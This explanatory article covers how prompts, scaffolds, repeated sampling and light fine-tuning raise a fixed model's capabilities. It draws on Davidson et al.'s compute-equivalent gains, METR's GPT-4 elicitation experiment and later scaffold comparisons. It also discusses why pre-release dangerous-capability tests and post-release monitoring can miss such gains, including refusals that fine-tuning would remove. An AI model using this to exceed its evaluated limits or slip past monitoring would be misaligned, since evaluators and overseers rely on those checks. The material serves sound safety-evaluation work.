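# Can AI Capabilities Jump Without Retraining? Post-Training Enhancements and "Unhobbling"

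## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

A post-training enhancement is a technique that improves the performance of an artificial intelligence (AI) model after its initial training. Some enhancements are just better-worded requests. Others connect the model to a web browser, run it many times and keep the best answer, or train it further on a small set of well-chosen examples. These techniques matter for policy because many proposals for governing AI rely on testing a model before its release. If a cheap enhancement can raise the model's abilities afterwards, the test understates what people will eventually be able to do with it.

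Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, argued that such techniques often improve test scores as much as several times more training would. Six months later Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, called such gains "unhobbling". He made them one of three drivers in his forecast that by 2027 there would be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any job a person can do remotely.

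### How developers make a model, and what each stage costs

A language model is a neural network, made up of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs a huge body of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the text badly. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably respond the way a user would want. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation alone cost about $50 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's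 leading model of 2023, with a range of $30 million to $90 million.

Post-training is all the training that follows. Much of it is fine-tuning, which continues the same process on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as examples of people following instructions well. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

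Inference is the computation done each time someone uses a model. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every answer the model gives. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates from press reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on computation for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. The balance depends heavily on how many customers a company has. The Chinese developer Z.ai spent $183 million on research and training computation in the first half of 2025 and only $9 million on inference.

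It is no longer safe to assume, as it was reasonable to do in 2023, that pre-training accounts for nearly the whole cost of making a model. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of the total training budget to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. Commercial models are far larger, so these percentages may not carry over to the largest ones. When Epoch AI converts computation into dollars, it assumes that chips run at 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent in pre-training. The same number of operations therefore costs more in reinforcement learning, which makes its share of the dollar cost larger than its share of the computation.

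### Three ways to improve a finished model

The lightest option is to leave the weights alone and change how the model is used. A user can rewrite the prompt or add a few solved examples to it. A programmer can build a scaffold, a program around the model that organises its steps, memory and tools. AutoGPT, a popular scaffold from 2023, had GPT-4 break a goal into sub-tasks, rank them, store them and carry them out one by one, with access to the internet. A system can also draw many answers from the same model and submit the most common one, so if fifty attempts at a problem end in 5 and twenty end in 4, it submits 5.

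*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, shows how much the prompt can matter. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has. When the prompt included a similar problem about tennis balls with only its answer, the model gave only an answer, 27, which is wrong. After the working was added to the tennis-ball example, the model wrote out its own steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

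Nobody had trained the model between the two attempts, so its weights were the same, and so was the question. The intermediate working is called a chain of thought, and it lets the model do one subtraction and one addition separately. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chain-of-thought prompting increases the compute needed for inference by up to ten times, because the worked steps in the original prompts were up to ten times as long as the answers.

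Light fine-tuning goes further by changing the weights, but it uses very little computation. Toolformer, a 2023 model with about six billion parameters, was fine-tuned this way to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. The fine-tuning took 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), for a total of about 260 million tokens. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this required roughly 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of the 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> used to pre-train the underlying model.

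Fine-tuning can also help without changing the model that produces the answers. Karl Cobbe and colleagues had a model attempt 7,500 math word problems, then fine-tuned a copy of it to predict which solutions were likely to be correct. On new problems, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the copy picked one. The one-time training took only about 0.05 percent as much compute as pre-training, but each use took far more compute than before.

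Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can need even less data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it helps weaker models catch up but does not by itself improve the best ones.

The most expensive option is to train the model much further. Developers of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 of September 2024, used reinforcement learning to train them to produce long chains of thought without the kind of prompt that Wei and colleagues had used. According to the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training alone. If so, that is striking evidence that a fixed base model has a lot of room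 for improvement, though the improvement may still be expensive. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post and so a weaker source, reports that Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model took more computation in reinforcement learning than its base model had taken in pre-training.

The 2023 claim concerns prompts, scaffolds, repeated sampling and light fine-tuning. People often shorten it, but the paper's title refers to improvement "without expensive retraining", and the word "expensive" matters because most of the methods require some training. Of the sixteen entries in the paper's summary table, eleven require fine-tuning, which costs from about 0.001 percent to about 10 percent as much as pre-training. Only four require no training: solved examples in the prompt, chain of thought, agents, and a method that searches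 through a branching tree of reasoning steps. (The remaining entry has no figure.) The term "post-training enhancement" can also be confusing, since it includes prompts, which involve no training.

The difference also determines who can use a technique. Anyone who can send text to a model can copy a prompt, but fine-tuning requires either the model's weights or a developer willing to offer fine-tuning as a service.

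### The compute-equivalent gain

These techniques are hard to compare because each one helps on different tests. A ten-point gain on a mathematics exam may be a larger or smaller achievement than a ten-point gain on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore express every improvement as the amount of training computation, or compute, that would have produced the same improvement.

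Take a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, and let *p* be its score on some benchmark, which is a standard test for AI models. Add the enhancement and measure again; the new score is *p\**. Now estimate *C′*, the compute that a model of the same family would need to reach *p\** without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the ratio of the two:

CEG = *C′* / *C*

In the paper's toy case, the enhanced model scores the same as an unenhanced model with five times the training compute, so *C′* is 5*C* and the gain is 5. A gain of 1 means the enhancement did not improve the score.

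Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points to a benchmark score without any enhancement, and that a new prompt adds 14 points. The prompt then improves the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10<sup>14/20</sup>, which gives a CEG of about 5. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 10 points on a second benchmark, the same 14-point improvement would give a CEG of 10<sup>14/10</sup>, or about 25. The CEG compares an enhancement with more training, so it can be large either because the enhancement helps a lot or because more training does little for that benchmark.

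The definition also sets a demanding standard for measurement, because the comparison is accurate only if both models make the best possible use of their training compute. It applies to one benchmark at a time. More pre-training tends to help with almost everything, whereas a calculator helps with sums, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the compute. The ratio also leaves out the cost of inference, which they report separately. A hundredfold increase in the cost of a single answer may hardly matter to somebody who wants to show once that a model can do a dangerous thing, but it could rule the technique out for a company with millions of users.

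Aschenbrenner's essay measures increases in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two OOMs and a threefold increase is about half of one. The fivefold gain in the toy example is about 0.7. The unit is useful because gains that multiply can be combined by adding their OOMs.

Aschenbrenner mostly counts effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a developer uses ten times as much compute, and its new algorithms need only a third as much compute as the old ones to reach the same result, effective compute grows thirtyfold, or by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Like the CEG, this measure converts a better method into an equivalent amount of training. Aschenbrenner, however, treats unhobbling separately from the algorithms that produce better base models, and concedes that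 the gains from unhobbling are hard to place on the same scale. Better data might help, but Epoch AI finds too little public information on how much compute companies use for post-training to establish a trend.

### Who made the claim, and in which version

The 2023 paper had four authors: Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation; Jean-Stanislas Denain of the University of California, Berkeley; Pablo Villalobos of Epoch; and Guillem Bas of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking group that studies global catastrophic risks. They calculated their estimates from other researchers' published results and ran no experiments of their own.

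OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he attributes the firing to seeking outside comments on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. He launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside the 165-page essay, so he had both money and reputation at stake in the forecast. He wrote that the essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

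Readers can take any of three claims from these two works, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

- **A fixed model can be improved cheaply.** To test this, it is enough to run the same model with and without the enhancement. The apple problem is a miniature case.
- **The gains are as large as those from much more training.** This needs a second comparison, with models that had more training compute and no enhancement. It is the claim that the CEG exists to measure.
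- **A released model can suddenly become far more capable in outsiders' hands.** Here the size of the gain on a benchmark is not enough. The improvement has to be large across abilities that matter, it has to arrive quickly, and people outside the developer have to be able to produce it with the access they have.

The word "jump" applies to the strongest of the three claims, the one about released models. Davidson and colleagues come close to making this claim when they write that many different actors could extend the abilities of leading models, "potentially in unanticipated ways", but a CEG has no date attached, so it cannot show that a gain was sudden. Aschenbrenner writes of jumps and of "step-changes in usefulness" from unhobbling, but the main jump in his forecast takes four years and combines unhobbling with far larger training runs and better algorithms. That jump is from GPT-4 to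 its successors, not a change in GPT-4 itself after its release.

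## What the 2023 paper estimated from published results

### Reading a gain off other people's experiments

Davidson and colleagues looked for papers that had tested an enhancement on models of several sizes, and searched the results for a smaller model with the enhancement that outscored a larger model without it, ideally one of the same design. The ratio of their training compute then gives a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain, but no upper bound. For example, if a small model with a better prompt outscores a plain model trained with nine times as much compute, a plain model would need more than nine times the small model's compute to match its score.

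The ratio is often easy to calculate. Training compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, on the same 300 billion tokens. A GPT-3 model with 26 times as many parameters as another therefore took about 26 times as much compute to train.

Some papers contained no such pair. If the enhanced model scored only slightly lower, Davidson and colleagues used the ratio as a rough estimate. If a paper reported results for plain models of several sizes, they plotted the scores against the logarithm of training compute, drew a straight line, and found where it reached the enhanced model's score. When a benchmark offered several pairs, they generally kept the highest ratio. This is reasonable for lower bounds, because the highest is the most informative, but it means a single lucky result can determine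 the estimate.

### Gains and costs of the five types

The survey sorts enhancements into tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (producing many answers and picking one) and data (better examples for fine-tuning). The table gives one example of each, on benchmarks where it did well.

| Type | Example | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Inference cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
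| Tools | Toolformer | above 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | above 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, a programming agent | above 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | Verification | above 26 on maths word problems | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Minerva | about 5 on science benchmarks, above 67 on hard mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

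Even for a single technique, the gain varies by task. On three kinds of question, Toolformer beat a version of GPT-3 trained with about 20 times as much compute, and on general question answering it beat a model trained with about seven times as much. It showed no significant improvement in translation, although it had a translation tool.

Minerva is Google's PaLM model, fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific text. The Minerva team kept the many symbols in formulas that standard text cleaning strips out. On the two hardest benchmarks, a Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat a plain PaLM with 540 billion, about 67 times as many. On the two easier ones, a 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the same PaLM, so the gain there was less than a factor of 9.

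### Two estimates worked through

Verification is the method of Karl Cobbe and colleagues, in which a model writes 100 solutions and a fine-tuned copy picks one. With this checker, a model of 6 billion parameters solved more word problems than one of 175 billion that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned to answer directly. Davidson and colleagues put the compute ratio at 26. (Dividing 175 by 6 gives 29, but 26 fits the 6.7 billion parameters of the nearest GPT-3 model.)

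The checker was trained on 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems. At roughly 200 tokens a solution, that makes 150 million tokens, or 0.05 percent of the 300 billion used in pre-training. In use, the system has to write 100 solutions and rate all 100 for every problem, which takes about 200 times as much compute as answering once. If the compute needed to run a model rises in proportion to its size, the small model with its checker uses seven or eight times as much compute per answer as the large model it outperforms, so it saves compute only in training.

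Hunter Lightman and colleagues later improved the checker. The original was trained only on whether a solution's final answer was right, so faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer counted as good. Lightman's team had people mark every step instead, a method called process feedback, and the score rose by about 8 percentage points.

Here Davidson and colleagues had no small model beating a large one, so they used a proportion. With the older kind of feedback, a model that had about 200 times more pre-training compute scored 72 percent where the smaller one scored 52. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a 200-fold increase buys 20 points, and 8 points correspond to

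CEG = 200<sup>8/20</sup> ≈ 8

The line is drawn through only two points, although the paper's method requires three model sizes. The compute figures also understate the resources needed. Fine-tuning took about 0.001 percent of pre-training compute, but inference took no extra compute only in comparison with the older checker, which already used a lot. The survey counts only compute, so it leaves out the work of the people who labeled 800,000 steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

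### Chain of thought on better-trained models

The chain-of-thought estimate comes from PaLM. On two sets of maths word problems, adding worked examples to the prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did. This implies a compute-equivalent gain of about 9.

This estimate is probably too high, because Google trained every size of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, and a larger model needs more text to make good use of its compute. Davidson and colleagues elsewhere use a rule of thumb in which the best number of tokens is about twice the square root of the training compute. For the largest PaLM, that is roughly 3 trillion tokens, four times what Google used. Much of the extra compute was wasted, which made the large model easier for the smaller one to match. OpenAI likewise trained both the 6.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter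 versions of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. By the same rule, that is about right for the smaller version but only about a quarter of what the larger one needed, so the verification estimate is probably too high as well.

In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested Anthropic's models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks with and without chain of thought. Davidson and colleagues expected these models to be less undertrained, because Anthropic's work came well after researchers had revised the rules for balancing model size and data. The gains were far smaller. At 52 billion parameters, they were between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight benchmarks.

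The eighth benchmark, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, gave an estimate of 0.05. This figure is meaningless because, without chain of thought, the 175-billion-parameter model did worse on AQuA than the 52-billion-parameter one, so the line used to convert points into compute sloped downwards. Yet chain of thought helped most on AQuA, where Lanham and colleagues found that it raised the larger model's score from 28 to 43 percent. It raised the score by between about 1 and 4 points on six of the other benchmarks and lowered it by nearly 5 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues.

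Better training explains only part of the drop from 9 to less than 2. These benchmarks are also less suited to chain of thought. Apart from AQuA, they involve less mathematics than the ones used with PaLM, and the model already scored 96 percent on one of them without chain of thought. Nobody has separated the effect of the fairer baseline from that of the less suitable tests. Still, the best single estimate of how much chain of thought helps on an average question is much closer to 2 than to 9.

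### Selective benchmarks and missing baselines

Researchers choose where to test the techniques they propose, and they are more likely to report a comparison with larger plain models when it makes the technique look good. One enhancement in the survey lets a model look up similar passages while it predicts text. Its gain was 43 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, between 8 and 17 on general web text, and almost nothing on two other datasets. The survey's largest lower bound, above 3,900, is for InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions in a way people like. That figure is based on how often people preferred its answers, which OpenAI had trained it to improve, and the model gained nothing on many standard language benchmarks.

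A gain measured on one size of model may not hold for another. Lanham and colleagues found that models with fewer than 13 billion parameters got little or no benefit from chain of thought. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the same measure to training methods, treats the gain as a function of compute, so a single multiplier is valid only at a stated level of compute. Davidson and colleagues did not try to extend their figures to larger models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that nearly all the techniques date from 2022 and 2023. Developers have long used some of them, such as instruction training, to build ordinary chatbots, so they cannot get that gain again.

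The survey can also understate the effect of enhancements, because it has no figures for some of the scaffolds that most changed what a model could do. Voyager, an agent built on GPT-4, plays the video game Minecraft by writing code for each new skill and saving it for later. Another GPT-4 system planned chemical syntheses and sent instructions to laboratory robots. A bare language model cannot do either, however much compute went into it, so there is no larger plain model to compare these systems with, and the gain cannot be meaningfully calculated.

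### The LATS agent and its cheaper rivals

The survey's summary gives one gain for agents, above 10, based on a single comparison. Andy Zhou and colleagues introduced the agent, known as LATS, in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023). On a programming problem, the model writes five candidate solutions, runs them against tests it has also written, and reflects on what went wrong. A search algorithm then picks the most promising candidate to build on, and the process repeats for up to eight rounds. Davidson and colleagues counted one call to write each candidate and one to reflect on it, so LATS uses 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 times the inference compute of a single answer.

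HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Zhou and colleagues reported 83.8 percent for GPT-3.5 with LATS and 80.1 percent for plain GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but common estimates put GPT-4's at about ten times GPT-3.5's, which is why the estimated gain is above 10.

The result did not hold up when Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, ran each system five times and added some simple alternatives. "Retry" runs the same model again, for up to five attempts in all, whenever its code fails the example tests supplied with the problem. "Warming" does the same but makes the output more random on later attempts. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

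| System | Average score on HumanEval | Cost of the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | $9.49 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |

Plain GPT-4 now beat GPT-3.5 with LATS by 9 points, at about a fifth of the price. The simple methods did better than LATS and cost far less, so LATS would have been very unlikely to come out ahead on equal budgets. These results used 2024 versions of the models, but the order was the same with versions from June 2023 (86.5 percent against 77.4). Kapoor and colleagues also found that Zhou's team had checked some solutions against only part of the official tests, which inflated scores by about 3 points, most of the original lead of 3.7.

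In the table, LATS covers 6.5 of the 15.7 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With the straight-line method and the same tenfold ratio of compute, this implies a gain of about 2.6. The scores for the June 2023 versions imply a gain of about 1.6.

Retrying is itself a post-training enhancement, and it improved GPT-4 for about 60 cents, so none of this shows that such enhancements fail. The rerun does undermine the belief that elaborate search explained the improvement. Kapoor and colleagues allow that elaborate search may help on harder problems, and Zhou's own results on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several Wikipedia articles, give some support for this. LATS answered 63 percent of the questions correctly, against 42 percent for a simpler agent with 250 attempts. In that test, however, the environment told the agent whether its answer was right, which real users usually cannot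 do. Davidson and colleagues derived a gain of about 400 from HotpotQA, using a line through two points, and called the estimate very uncertain.

More recent work suggests that a scaffold's value depends on the model inside it. For models that already use tools well, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that search trees, separate planners and teams of workers added little to a plain coding agent and often made it worse. The paper suggests that this is because developers now train models to do what scaffolds used to do for them. Smaller models still benefit from scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points on one platform, and scaffolds built by stronger models raised it by 31.

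### Why the gains do not multiply

If one enhancement improves a model as much as five times the compute, and another as much as ten times, the two together are equivalent to fifty times the compute only if each helps as much with the other present as it does alone. A checker and a majority vote, for example, both help on problems that the model gets right in some of its attempts, so adding the second doesn't help on problems the first has already solved.

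AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, combined six improvements, and the survey estimates their joint gain at about 6. If each had given a separate gain of 5, the gains would have multiplied to more than 15,000. Adding the improvements one at a time raised the share of problems solved from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, but most of the rise came from two of them, and some of the others lowered the score slightly.

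The Minerva estimates show how much the multiplier can vary between problem sets. Adding a majority vote to the fine-tuned model raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on one set of maths problems, a factor of 1.2. On MATH, a harder set, it raised the gain from 1,700 to 1,200,000, a factor of about 700. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as enhancements are combined, but they found few studies that tested techniques both separately and together. In *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a follow-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to turn the estimates into a trend over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments on how the techniques combine were needed.

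### How the headline figure changed in retelling

The abstract of the 2023 paper puts most of the gains above 5x and some above 20x. The summary that follows changes "some" to "many". After discussing limitations, the paper describes the gains as worth "one or two orders of magnitude" of pre-training. On Epoch's website, Davidson and colleagues give "5 to 20x" under the title and "between 5x and 30x" in the text. Both ranges have an upper limit, although the abstract gives only lower bounds. The subtitle also says the gains come at less than 1 percent of the cost. That figure excludes inference and is inconsistent with Minerva's 10 percent.

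Other writers have taken the figure in different directions:

- The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a review of 16 methods that improved systems about as much as five times more pre-training would. That is the cautious end of the range, although two of the 16 methods have no estimate at all.
- *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites the paper for the view that enhancements are unlikely to lift a model to the level of one with orders of magnitude more compute. This is sensible as a judgement about overall ability, where the gains are narrower than on single benchmarks, but it sits awkwardly beside the paper's own "one or two orders of magnitude".
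- *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute grew between 100,000-fold and a million-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and closer to ten million-fold with enhancements included. Adding them in this way treats gains on particular benchmarks as if they were general.

The largest restated figure comes from *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In an argument about what governments might achieve by combining models with restricted data, they cite the 2023 paper for specialised datasets that improve performance as much as using 1,000 times more pre-training compute would. They do not say which estimate they mean, but the closest match is the 1,700 for fine-tuning Minerva on scientific text, measured on MATH.

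That number comes from a straight line fitted to the scores of the plain PaLM models. The smallest and largest differ in compute by a factor of only 67, so a gain of 1,700 depends on extending the line far beyond any PaLM that Google had trained. Davidson and colleagues wrote that some of the estimates from this fit "seem implausibly high" and suspected that the line did not describe how scores rise. Their summary table instead uses the direct comparison, which gives a gain above 67 for the same fine-tuning and benchmark.

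## Experiments on fixed models, and the case for safety margins

### What a test before release can miss

A developer that finds dangerous abilities in a new model can withhold it or restrict access. But a test before release can only use the prompts, tools and scaffolds that exist at the time, so its result is a lower bound on what the model will eventually be able to do. Later enhancements can increase the danger by making the model more capable in general, as a scaffold for planning and correcting mistakes does, or by improving a single dangerous skill, as a connection to laboratory equipment might.

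Rules that apply only to large training runs have a similar weakness. A government that tracked large quantities of AI chips could identify the few companies able to train a leading model, but it would not notice someone fine-tuning an existing model or building a scaffold for it, because both take so little compute.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test models with the best enhancements available and add a safety buffer. With a buffer, protective measures begin below the level of ability judged dangerous, which leaves room for later enhancements to improve the model. Developers can also monitor how customers use a model and block risky uses, which reduces the need for enhanced testing and a buffer. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models already requires monitoring after release, as Goemans and colleagues note. Monitoring works only while the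 model runs on computers that the developer can observe, so it offers little protection once the weights are public or stolen.

Davidson and colleagues take their example of a buffer from Anthropic's 2023 safety policy. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 percent of its attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed at least half the tasks. A model that succeeded one time in ten on half the tasks, and never on the rest, would reach the threshold with an average success rate of 5 percent.

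This rule protects well against users who simply try again. If attempts are independent, a user who makes 22 of them at a task with a 10 percent success rate has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The rule protects less well against an enhancement that makes a previously impossible task possible. The right size for a buffer therefore depends on how much people can improve a finished model, which has to be determined by experiment.

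### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published such an experiment in March 2024. It had recommended a safety margin in its example evaluation protocol and wanted a rough idea of how large the margin should be.

METR tested three versions of GPT-4: the pre-trained base model, the first public release, and the June 2023 update. It also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because that version probably had a different base model, so any difference in its scores might not have come from post-training.

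METR then built four agents of increasing complexity:

- The basic agent had a short prompt and could run commands and Python programs.
- The chat agent used OpenAI's own format for messages and for calling tools.
- The "all tools" agent added file editing, web browsing, vision and aids to structured reasoning, along with better prompts.
- The most elaborate agent generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a second model rated highest. METR had fine-tuned this second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

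The test had 195 tasks that METR expected to be moderately easy. They included programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers, simple web services, rough numerical estimates and difficult science questions. Question answering and reasoning made up 61 percent of the total score, and cybersecurity only 2 percent. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its performance had levelled off.

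| Model and agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic agent | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic agent | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, most elaborate agent | 38% ± 6 |

METR calculated that OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points (the rounded scores differ by 25). This was about as much as METR's best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own prompts, tools and scaffolds added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two scores are independent, the margin of error on that gain is about 8.5 points either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to 16 points.

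The 26 points show what a developer can do with full access to its own model. An outsider normally starts from the released version, which scored 30 percent. METR was a skilled outsider with a lot of free compute from OpenAI and a strong interest in finding hidden abilities, yet its gains were far smaller than those OpenAI had already made. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers can make large gains, but weak evidence that outsiders can. Two popular outside tools, AutoGPT and a version of the ReAct agent, scored noticeably lower than METR's basic agent with the same model.

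The gap between the two gains may be exaggerated. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts would have raised the 5 percent and reduced OpenAI's share. METR also chose some groups of tasks because a GPT-4 Turbo agent had already succeeded on a few tasks in them, which may have inflated the differences between agents.

Other limitations suggest that outsiders could do better than METR. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, whereas someone with the weights could train the model more thoroughly. It never fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations of the tasks, an obvious technique. Few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities, and OpenAI may have trained the model less for those abilities, which would leave more to gain. METR expected substantial room for improvement.

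### Deciding which failures to count

Evaluators cannot try every possible enhancement before a release. METR's guidelines for them propose a way to estimate what a moderate amount of further work would achieve. The evaluator fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, gives it the best available scaffold, and examines the tasks it still fails.

METR calls some failures spurious because they have an easy, general fix. For example, a model might refuse a task on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would probably change, or submit an answer without checking it, despite having most of its token budget left. The evaluator can repair such a failure and continue, or count the attempt as a success. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to reduce these on a separate set of practice tasks, but does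 not correct any that occur in the final test. A third group of failures has a fix that could cause problems on other tasks. For instance, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one told to check less may make more mistakes on other tasks. The evaluator can either repair these failures in the final test or work on them beforehand and accept any that remain.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses. Still, the procedure addresses the weakness of testing before release, because it counts capabilities that an outsider could easily unlock.

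### Later comparisons of scaffolds

Since METR's experiment, researchers have run much stronger models in different scaffolds. The differences in score range from almost nothing to more than 30 points, largely because the researchers made different kinds of comparisons.

Scores can differ greatly between scaffolds when one suits the task poorly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a leaderboard for agents, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with a scaffold for software engineering and 34 percent with a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score fell from 46 to 12 percent. A tester who used only the general scaffold would have badly underestimated both models. But this doesn't mean outsiders could add 34 points to a model its developer had already tested with a good scaffold.

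Several comparisons of established scaffolds found much smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the same model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 on AI research tasks in three scaffold settings. The models' ranking stayed the same across settings, and their best scores barely changed. *BankerToolBench* (2026) likewise found that the scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of investment banking work and a large effect on running time.

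In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on a test of command-line work in one scaffold and lost to it in three others by up to 30 points. For most of the models, the best scaffold also changed from one benchmark to the next. Evaluators therefore have to try several scaffolds on the abilities that matter, and they can't assume that a scaffold that works well for one model will suit another.

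SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in Python software, gives the clearest view of change over time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the best externally built agents against the best models running in a minimal scaffold. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the advantage of the external scaffolds peaked at almost 40 percent in late 2024 and has since shown signs of shrinking. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a 2025 article co-written by Jean-Stanislas Denain, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, reports that changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that the effect is larger for weaker models.

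Published scores fit this pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports scores of 23.2 to 38.8 percent for GPT-4o in different scaffolds, but a narrower range of 73.2 to 77.6 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range combines two versions of the model, so the effect of the scaffold alone may be even smaller.

The benchmark could partly explain the apparent convergence. AISI warns that models may be approaching the highest practical score, or that scaffold builders may not have caught up with the newest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the most widely used version of the test is increasingly contaminated, meaning that material from it has entered training data. A model that has already seen a solution depends less on a good scaffold. Scores also still had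 room to improve in early 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that model scores rose significantly after Epoch upgraded its scaffold and re-tested key models.

### Paying for more inference

Letting a fixed model work for longer has become one of the best-documented ways to get better results from it, and even someone who cannot build a better scaffold can do it. Testers often limit how long a model works to save money.

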